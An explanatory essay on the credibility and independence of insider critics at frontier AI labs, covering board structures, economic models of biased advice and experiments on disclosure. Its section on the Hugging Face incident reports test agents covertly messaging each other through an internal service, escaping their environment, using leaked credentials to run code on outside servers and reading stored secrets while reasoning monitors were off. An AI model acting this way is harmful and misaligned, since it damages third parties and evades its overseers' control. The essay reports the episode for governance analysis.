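# Can insiders of frontier AI labs be credible independent critics?

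## Who counts as an insider critic, and what independence means

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also publish safety claims, which are statements that a model, a practice or a level of risk is acceptable. Most of the evidence for or against these claims, such as unreleased models, training records and internal test logs, stays inside the company. So the people best placed to know whether a safety claim is true usually depend on the lab for a salary, a board seat or access.

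An insider critic is a person who holds a position at an organisation and publicly evaluates it. The argument for listening to such people is that hardly anyone else has seen the evidence, and the argument against is that the organisation can reward them, remove them or decide what they may publish.

### The roles

An outside director sits on an organisation's board but is not an employee or executive. An advisory scientist is an outside expert whom the company appoints to give advice, but who has no power to make decisions. One example of this advisory role is OpenAI's planned Frontier Risk Council, which would bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with the company's teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). An ethics board is a standing group that a company sets up to review the ethics of its products or plans. Insider critics can also be ordinary employees, especially safety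 researchers. Embedded assessors work for an outside evaluation organisation and get access inside the lab to check its safety work.

The table gives the usual arrangement for each. Individual contracts differ, sometimes a lot.

| Role | Who appoints and removes them | Who pays them | What they can see | May they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside director | Whoever controls the board seats | Usually the organisation they oversee | What management brings to the board, plus answers to their questions | Opinions, yes; confidential facts, no |
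| Advisory scientist | The company | Usually the company | What the company chooses to show | Opinions, yes; confidential facts only with consent |
| Ethics board member | The company, which can also dissolve the board | The company, if anyone | The products and plans it submits for review | Depends on the board's charter |
| Employee | The company | The company, often partly in shares | Their own team's work and much of the internal discussion | Research after company approval; personal criticism at some risk to the job |
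| Embedded assessor | Their own organisation, but the lab picks the organisation and can refuse individuals | Their own organisation; the lab may cover costs | The models and records that the contract lists | Yes, after the lab has checked for confidential material |

The embedded assessor holds no position at the lab and so, strictly speaking, is not an insider critic. The role belongs in the comparison because it is meant to provide an insider's knowledge without an insider's dependence on the lab, but only partly does so. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers themselves, a concern that experts raised in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

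### Four respects of independence

Independence means freedom from the evaluated organisation in four respects: money, appointment and removal, control over publication, and personal loyalty.

Besides wages, financial ties include holding shares in the lab or running another firm that does business with it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to have profiles on its website, according to a review by the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). Appointment and removal concern who can appoint a critic and who can remove one. Control over publication, or editorial control, is the final say over what is published from an evaluation. Personal loyalty includes ties to former colleagues, friendships, the hope of a future job and belief in the company's mission. It is the hardest of the four to check because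 no contract records it.

Corporate rules define independence more narrowly. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) that requires most directors of its for-profit company to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board" (the for-profit company's board). The board therefore decides whether its own members are independent. The definition also does not cover publication, so a director can meet it and still be unable to tell the public anything.

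A single critic can also be free in one respect and bound in another, and calling such a critic "independent" or "not independent" would leave out most of what a reader wants to know. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to a six-week embedded assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices. OpenAI approves each person who enters and decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and the report may not include results about internal-only models.

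### Knowing, speaking and being believed

The term "credible critic" combines three questions: whether the person is informed, whether they can speak, and whether the audience should believe them. The answers can differ for the same person.

A director may know a great deal about a lab but be unable to repeat it, while a university professor with no ties to any lab can speak freely but may have seen nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR knew much more than it could publish, and readers of the public report can't tell how much more.

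An employee may be free on paper to disagree and still expect to suffer for it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while one of the researchers said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. Whichever account is right, colleagues who saw the firings have learned something about the risk of speaking out.

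The audience decides whether to believe an insider, and the insider's honesty alone does not settle the question. If management has told an honest director nothing, the director's reassurance will be sincere but worthless. A critic with an obvious motive may produce a document that anyone can check, and then the motive hardly matters.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have the most formal power of any insiders, but the law restricts them more than their titles suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding (the duty of care) and to put the corporation's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). The duty of loyalty also requires confidentiality. Directors get very wide access to the corporation's information, and in return they may not use or reveal it against the corporation's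 interests.

Under the duty of care, a director should find out about a failed safety test, but the duty of loyalty means keeping the details in the boardroom. A director who disagrees with the board can argue, vote against it, ask for the objection to be recorded in the minutes, or resign. The director may still say in public that the whole industry is moving too fast, or criticise a practice that the company has already disclosed, but mostly can't reveal the specific, unpublished facts that would let an outsider check the criticism.

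OpenAI is a complicated case because the directors of its nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, under the memorandum with the California Attorney General. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. One could argue that a director who warns the public about a dangerous model is being loyal to that mission, even if the warning costs the company money. That argument is reasonable, but relying on it to disclose confidential documents would be risky. Going to the state would be safer. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, members of one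 of the nonprofit board's committees must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, so a regulator may hear things that the public does not.

Loyalty means something different at Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law also pursue a stated public purpose. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's for-profit company has the same legal form, but on safety and security its directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits.

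### The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. Its control comes from special voting rights, which let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member until September 2024, when the company put the committee under independent directors (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). The 2025 memorandum gives the SSC oversight of safety and security practices in developing and deploying models across the whole enterprise. A contract between the Foundation and the Group is to give it "an effective approval right" over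 the Group's actions in this area. The SSC can also require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

That is a veto, at least on paper, but other people normally decide first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update the framework.

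The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the Group's board but may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives the information the Group's directors regularly get, plus any other information they get on safety and security. This access is generous, but it depends on what management tells the directors. If a problem never reaches the Group's board, Kolter won't learn of it under this clause, and the SSC has to discover it by asking.

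Kolter testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, counts this in the committee's favour but points out that nobody outside knows which models were involved or why. The coalition also found no public evidence that the SSC, whose members are all part-time, has any dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority or said how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's approval right extends.

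Overlap between the boards weakens the separation further. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page hostile to the company. The other two are Kolter and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The nine must attend yearly training from the Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers on keeping their duties to the mission separate from private interests.

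### The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) influences the company through the people who run it, whereas the SSC can act on a particular model. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They use a special class of stock to elect and remove the "Class T" directors, who are to make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The stock carries no right to profits and generally no vote on other stockholder matters. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major board actions, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains, and they advise the board and the company's leadership.

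The trust looks more independent than most bodies of its kind, both financially and in how its members are appointed, since the trustees elect their own successors. But a vacancy can remove its majority on the board. In early October 2026 the trust held four of the board's seven seats, and one of the four was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, gives this count and notes that the trust agreement is not public.

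The share sale will change the balance of power again. Just before it closes, Anthropic is to issue a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, to a company controlled by its seven co-founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. The trustees are thus independent of the founders' money, but they keep their power only as long as founders and employees don't join to overrule them.

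### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Several disputes about insiders and labs are about the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of the event.

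In May, during training, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving files in an internal service for installing software. Other agents found the files, and the service became a message board. By 26 May an agent had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. When heavy agent traffic crashed the service on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

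The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere. They found Hugging Face passwords and keys exposed on the internet and used them with previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories and, inside OpenAI's own systems, read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than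 a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later published a separate investigation. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI's own account says that people inside the company saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in, but that the knowledge did not reach those who could have acted on it. On this main point, the account is unflattering enough to the company to be believable. Not For Private Gain adds, from OpenAI's disclosures, that on 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident, but the coalition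 could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

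## What theory predicts about informed but dependent critics

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is easier to believe because so much of it embarrasses OpenAI. Economists have worked out when this kind of inference holds, using models of an expert who knows more than the audience and wants something from it. They mostly had lobbyists, salespeople and company boards in mind, so the models don't fit AI labs perfectly. The models still let a reader estimate, in rough numbers, how much to learn from an insider's verdict.

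### Advice from a biased expert

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert knows a fact that a decision maker doesn't. The expert sends a message, and the decision maker then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the message is free to send, nobody can check it, and it commits nobody to anything.

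Suppose the fact is a model's safety, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The public wants its estimate as close to the truth as possible. The insider wants that estimate to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b, the bias, perhaps because the insider owns shares in the lab. The public knows b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the one it wants. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.

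The insider can't credibly report the exact value. If the public believed exact reports, an insider who saw 0.5 would report 0.5 plus b. The public would learn to subtract b, the insider would add more, and exact reports would stop being informative.

Coarse reports can still be credible, though. Suppose b is 0.1, and the insider calls the model "poor" when its true value is below 0.3 and "good" when it is above. The public's best estimates are then the midpoints of those ranges, 0.15 after "poor" and 0.65 after "good". An insider who sees exactly 0.3 would like the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. The insider therefore does better by saying "poor" at any lower value and "good" at any higher one, so self-interest is enough to keep these reports honest.

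With more messages, each one has to cover a stretch of the scale 4b longer than the one below it. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) derives from this that a report can have N distinguishable messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Two messages need a bias b below 1/4, three need b below 1/12 and four need b below 1/24, so an insider with a bias of 1/4 or more can convey nothing. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few values of b, and its last column compares the public's average squared error with what it would be if the insider said nothing.

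| Bias b | Messages possible | Share of the scale each covers, from worst to best | Cut in the public's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 4%, 12%, 20%, 28%, 36% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 13%, 33%, 53% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 30%, 70% | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 10%, 90% | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 0% |

A moderately biased insider is therefore still worth listening to, and their bad news is more precise than their good news. At a bias of 0.05, the worst report places the model in the bottom 13% of the scale, while the best report covers more than half of it. Wolitzky (2024) makes a related point in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, which is that a speaker whom everyone knows to be biased upwards can credibly "confess" that things are as bad as they could be. This is the reason for giving extra weight to the embarrassing parts of OpenAI's account.

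Distrust can also sustain itself. If the public ignores everything an insider says, the insider has no reason to choose words carefully, so the public is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling, and it is always a possible outcome of cheap talk. In the uniform-quadratic case, the insider loses too, because both sides do better on average when the insider conveys more. An insider who wants the public to listen therefore has a reason to reduce the bias openly, for example by selling the shares.

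Bias also changes with circumstances. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who wants headquarters to build more capacity, especially when demand is strong. In their main example, the manager can convey five distinctions about local conditions after news of weak demand but none after news of strong demand. At an AI lab, an insider's conflict of interest is probably greatest just before a big release or a share sale, when the public most wants to hear from insiders.

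Even a very biased insider may be credible about comparisons. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it is, and so can credibly tell the buyer which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an employee who would never admit that a model is unsafe might honestly say which of two risks needs more work. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for one of the goods could determine what the seller says. An employee who wants funding for research on one of the two risks would have such a preference.

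### Evidence and costly signals

Cheap talk is the worst case, because the audience can check nothing. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most other models of direct communication assume the informed party can withhold evidence but can't lie. Grossman and Milgrom each developed this approach in 1981, and its best-known finding is that informed parties tend to disclose their evidence. For example, if several labs could each publish a safety test result, and everyone knows they all have one, the lab with the best result publishes. Readers conclude that the silent labs did worse, so the lab with the next-best result publishes too, and this continues until only the lab with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing.

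The argument fails when silence has an innocent explanation. A director who says nothing about a failed test may be hiding it, may never have heard of it, or may be keeping quiet because the duty of loyalty requires it. A lab that owns its results and could publish them has fewer innocent reasons to stay silent, so its silence deserves more suspicion than its director's.

A speaker without checkable evidence can still send a costly signal, which is an action worth taking only if the speaker's message is true. A warranty is one example, because it costs the maker of a reliable machine very little and the maker of an unreliable one a lot. According to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, most research on very biased experts treats such costs as the source of credibility. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in a paper she co-wrote in 2023.

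If a researcher gives up shares worth $1 million to criticise a lab, that is good evidence that the researcher is sincere, since few people would give up so much to say something they don't believe. It is much weaker evidence that the criticism is correct, because the shares are worth just as much to a researcher who has misread the test results. People often overlook this difference when an insider resigns in protest. A public prediction that later events will test is a better signal of accuracy, because only critics who turn out to be wrong suffer for it.

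Labs can also send costly signals. When OpenAI agreed to let Transluce keep editorial control of its report, OpenAI took a risk that is small if its alignment tests are good and large if they are bad. OpenAI's right to request redactions reduces that risk, so outsiders can infer less from the agreement.

### What management tells a critic

Crawford and Sobel assume that the expert is informed. Company directors depend on the chief executive for much of their information. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) examine when the chief executive will share it.

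In their model a board both advises the chief executive and monitors the chief executive's decisions, and it needs company information for both jobs. Sharing that information brings better advice, which the chief executive likes. It also helps the board to overrule decisions, which the chief executive dislikes, partly for wanting a somewhat different project and partly for enjoying control. Directors with fewer ties to the chief executive find it easier to interfere and do so more often. If the board's independence is I, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chief executive shares information as long as

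σ²ₘ − σ² ≥ I · σ² · (v − σ²).

σ²ₘ is the chief executive's uncertainty about which project is best when there is no useful advice, σ² is the uncertainty left after an informed board advises, and v is how much the chief executive values control. The left side is the gain from better advice. The right side is the loss from extra interference, minus the benefit of that interference coming from an informed board. If v is large enough, there is a level of board independence above which the chief executive tells the board nothing, and this level falls as v rises.

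Shareholders may therefore do best with a friendlier board. The case for one is strongest when the chief executive is usually the only person with the information, and the leaders of an AI lab are often close to that position. But a chief executive who values control very highly would tell the truth only to a feeble board, so shareholders may then prefer a fully independent board, even though it would have less information.

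Adams and Ferreira's model doesn't imply that labs should fill their boards with friends of management, because it identifies the board that is best for shareholders and doesn't count harm to the public. A friendly director also hears more partly because the chief executive expects less interference, and the public gains nothing from a well-informed director who neither acts nor speaks. The model also leaves out other sources inside the company. In the Hugging Face case, an internal team had seen some of the warning signs in May, and a director who could talk directly to such teams would depend less on the chief executive's candour. Adams and Ferreira say that more independence won't improve governance unless boards also get better access to information.

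Another solution is to give advising and oversight to separate boards, as German companies do with a management board and a supervisory board. In the model, the chief executive tells the advisers everything, and the best supervisory board is fully independent. But a chief executive who values control tells the supervisory board nothing, so it has to find things out for itself. OpenAI has a slightly similar arrangement, with a foundation board above a company board. But the separation only works if the advisers don't pass on what they hear, and most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards. The overlap should give the overseers more information, but it also gives executives a reason to be careful about what they tell the company's board.

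### Leaving, speaking up and loyalty

An insider who discovers a problem still has to decide what to do about it. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguishes two responses to decline in a firm, organisation or state. People can leave ("exit") or stay to complain or push for change ("voice"), and loyalty influences which they choose.

Lowenstein (2025), a journalist writing about the book, uses a restaurant to explain the difference. A customer who says the hamburger is overcooked identifies the problem, but one who stops coming leaves the owner guessing. Outsiders have the same difficulty when a safety researcher quits a lab. The resignation suggests that something may be wrong, but it could equally be about pay, a manager or a better offer. If the researcher is bound by a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company, outsiders may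 never learn the reason. Lowenstein also points out that employees can still leave after complaining, but can't go back to arguing in meetings once they have left.

Hirschman's main worry was that voice suffers when the most valuable members leave. AI labs look vulnerable to this because the researchers best able to find fault with a safety test are also those who can most easily get another job. Being able to leave easily makes people less likely to complain, but it gives managers more reason to listen when they do. Departures can even provoke voice. Hirschman later wrote about East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration helped prompt street protests by people who wanted to stay.

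Loyalty delays criticism. Hirschman noticed that immigrants to the United States had given up so much to get there that they felt compelled to be happy, and put off admitting any doubts. When they could no longer suppress their doubts, they spoke up with unusual force. Someone who has turned down other careers to join a lab, and has told friends that it was the right thing for the world, may behave similarly. If so, the contentment of devoted staff is weak evidence that all is well, and their eventual criticism deserves attention. In a workplace, however, managers may treat any complaint as disloyal, and loyal employees may then never complain.

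### How much one verdict should change a reader's mind

A reader can combine knowledge, freedom and bias in a single calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The reader needs a starting belief, and needs to know how often the critic would give the same verdict if the claim were sound and if it were unsound:

P(sound | verdict) = P(sound) · P(verdict | sound) ÷ [P(sound) · P(verdict | sound) + P(unsound) · P(verdict | unsound)]

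In an example with invented numbers, 700 of 1,000 safety claims are sound, so the reader starts out 70% confident in each. An insider under pressure criticises 5% of the sound claims (35) and 20% of the unsound ones (60). The insider endorses the other 905, of which 665 are sound, so an endorsement raises the reader's confidence from 70% to only about 73%. Of the 95 claims that the insider criticises, 35 are sound, so criticism cuts confidence to about 37%.

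A hypothetical outsider can speak freely but has seen less and so makes more mistakes, objecting to 30% of the sound claims and 60% of the unsound ones. The third row of the table shows the insider with the same knowledge as before but enough protection to criticise 60% of the unsound claims.

| Critic | Criticises sound claims | Criticises unsound claims | Confidence after endorsement | Confidence after criticism |
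|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured insider | 5% | 20% | 73% | 37% |
| Free outsider, poorer access | 30% | 60% | 80% | 54% |
| Protected insider | 5% | 60% | 85% | 16% |

Criticism is stronger evidence when it comes from a pressured insider than from an outsider, and the reverse is true of praise. Which critic is more useful therefore depends on the decision. A regulator who approves a model only when more than 75% confident in it will approve after the outsider's praise, but never after the insider's. A regulator who blocks a model only when confidence falls below 50% will block it after the insider's criticism, but not after the outsider's.

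Protection improves both verdicts. The insider in the third row knows no more than the one in the first, but this insider's endorsement raises readers' confidence to 85%, because they know the insider would probably have objected if there had been grounds to. Protecting critics, which companies tend to see as a concession, is also the only way to give their own experts' praise much credibility.

The same arithmetic applies if insiders never praise a claim and either criticise it or say nothing. Silence from the protected insider then leaves the reader 85% confident that the claim is sound, compared with 73% after silence from the pressured insider. If a contract forbids all criticism, the insider will be silent whether or not the claim is sound, so the reader's confidence stays at 70%.

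The weakest point of this exercise is that readers don't know these percentages in practice. A reader who mistakes a pressured insider for a protected one will be 85% confident after an endorsement that justifies only 73% confidence. A lab can therefore benefit from appearing to tolerate criticism when it doesn't, unless outsiders can see the contracts and find out what happened to earlier critics.

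The example also assumes that protecting insiders doesn't change what they know. This may not hold, since management may share less with someone who is free to criticise, as Adams and Ferreira argue. If the protected insider sees fewer documents and so catches only 35% of the unsound claims, an endorsed claim is about 77% likely to be sound. If the insider catches only 20%, protection has no benefit. Protection therefore has to come with a right to information, or the lab can quietly undo it by withholding documents.

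### When a warning serves the lab

The discussion so far has assumed that insiders gain by reassuring the public. Insiders at AI labs sometimes gain by alarming it instead, and their warnings then lose the credibility that comes from speaking against their own interests.

A lab that calls its new model dangerous is also telling investors and customers that the model is powerful. A warning about the speed of the whole industry may slow down rivals or attract researchers who care about safety. Regulation can also help an established lab, because a testing rule that costs $20 million a year is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business. An employee who criticizes the lab may be about to join a competitor or may have lost an argument over computing resources. Outside directors think about their next board seat, and whether criticism helps them get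 it depends on whether other boards want tough directors or agreeable ones.

These motives matter because criticism is stronger evidence when the critic rarely attacks sound claims. If the pressured insider in the example criticised 15% of sound claims instead of 5%, criticism would lower the reader's confidence only to 64%, barely below where it started. Crawford and Sobel's model has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the audience knows which way the expert is biased, and readers of a lab's warning often don't know this.

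The suspicion that labs issue warnings for publicity can go too far. A warning can be true even if it is good for business. Warnings also frighten customers, help plaintiffs and give governments a reason to intervene, so a lab that only wanted publicity could find safer ways to get it.

The content of a warning often helps to tell the cases apart. A general statement that advanced AI could be dangerous applies to every lab and does little harm to the speaker's own. A specific admission about the lab's own conduct is harder to explain as marketing. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, the disclosure that its agents exploited previously unknown software flaws is embarrassing, but it also advertises their abilities. The admission that OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring software has no such benefit, so it is more credible as a confession.

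### Who joins and who stays

The calculation also treats the critic as randomly chosen, but labs choose their staff and advisers, and these people choose the lab. Someone who thinks building frontier AI is reckless will rarely apply for a job doing it. Those who do join are more likely to find the lab's safety claims plausible before seeing any evidence, and legal protection doesn't change this. Labs that talk a lot about safety may also attract people who worry more about AI than the average outsider. These people won't necessarily be tougher on their employer, because they can fear the technology and still trust their own lab with it.

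Departures further distort how common criticism appears to be. If 20 of a lab's 100 safety researchers concluded that its practices were inadequate and 15 of them left, a survey of the remaining 85 would find five critics, or 6%, down from 20%. The lab could truthfully say that nearly all of its safety researchers support its practices. Interviews with only the 15 who left would make criticism seem more common than it was.

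The same problem arises with boards, where it also affects the research. In a survey of board research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest that many studies are best read as describing both how companies select directors and what those directors then do, together. If a lab's independent directors never object to a release, they may be timid or badly informed, but the lab may also have appointed people who already agreed with it, or its releases may have been fine.

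## Experiments on advisers, dissenters and their audiences

The models in the previous section mostly assume that insiders know the truth and choose how much of it to tell, and that audiences know which way each insider is biased. Psychologists and economists have tested versions of both assumptions in experiments. The typical participant was a student playing for a few dollars, so the results are better evidence that a bias exists than of its likely size inside a frontier lab.

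### Do conflicted experts know that they are biased?

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. In one problem, a sports retailer sells one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counts every fee as income for the current year. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

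Eight percentage points is a large effect for a small change to a questionnaire, especially since these auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the statistical evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.037), and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The experiment also can't show whether the auditors believed their answers or were giving an imaginary client what it wanted.

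Two further experiments examined that question with paid volunteers instead of auditors. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone in a group read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients, then privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. The agents no longer had a reason to favour their clients, but in the first of these experiments, sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

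The agents realised that their role had affected them, but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

The bias in these private valuations did not differ significantly between pay schemes. Some agents received a flat $9, some were paid according to the client's result, and some could hope for up to $10 of future business from the client. I would not conclude much from this, since 56 agents spread over three schemes and two roles leaves about nine for each combination of scheme and role, enough to detect only a large effect. It is more telling that agents on the flat fee sided with their clients even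 though they gained nothing by doing so.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that agents may have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given in public. A lab employee who has signed a safety report would have the same motive, so readers of that employee's later opinions hardly need to know which explanation is right.

Crawford and Sobel's model doesn't account for experts who are sincerely wrong. If an expert's role has biased their own estimate, even complete honesty won't correct it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An advisory scientist who works alongside a lab's staff may therefore be biased in its favour even if they take no money from it. When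 such a scientist sincerely says that a model is safe enough, a reader would do better to ask for the test results than for a promise of good faith.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make advisers declare it, so that listeners can take it into account. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design.

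The researchers divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators. Six jars each held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then guessed how much money it held. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess.

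The average jar held $18.16. In one version of the experiment, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more, up to $5.50, when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators learned of this conflict in only one of those two versions, from a large, bold note directly under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average per jar | Interests aligned | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
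|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when their conflict of interest was hidden, and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Cain and his co-authors propose that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount what they say ("strategic exaggeration"), or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned ("moral licensing").

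The estimators discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more after the warning, but the suggestions had risen by $4. They made larger errors and earned about a fifth less. However, the extra discounting was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the loss of earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052). The task was also flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. This is why the average guess under disclosure looks almost perfect even though the individual guesses were worse.

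A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses near the campus, avoided the flaw. Advisers saw recent sale prices of comparable homes, stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds, and wrote out any disclosure by hand. Advisers who had a conflict but didn't disclose it suggested prices about $31,000 above their own estimates, and those who disclosed it suggested prices about $52,000 above. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more when the conflict was disclosed, but still not enough to offset the higher suggestions. They earned $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without.

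A later direct replication again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. On its own, it found little or no effect on listeners, although in the two experiments combined, listeners were financially worse off with disclosure. The finding about advisers is therefore firmer than the one about listeners.

Listeners seem to adjust so little because they still start from a number they know is slanted when they have nothing better. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated the population of the United States, then about 281 million, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from a person trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestion pulled their answers strongly towards it, and none of the warnings measurably weakened this effect.

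In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. A lab scientist's reassurance is therefore probably less misleading when it appears next to an outside assessor's findings than when it comes with a disclosure of the scientist's shares.

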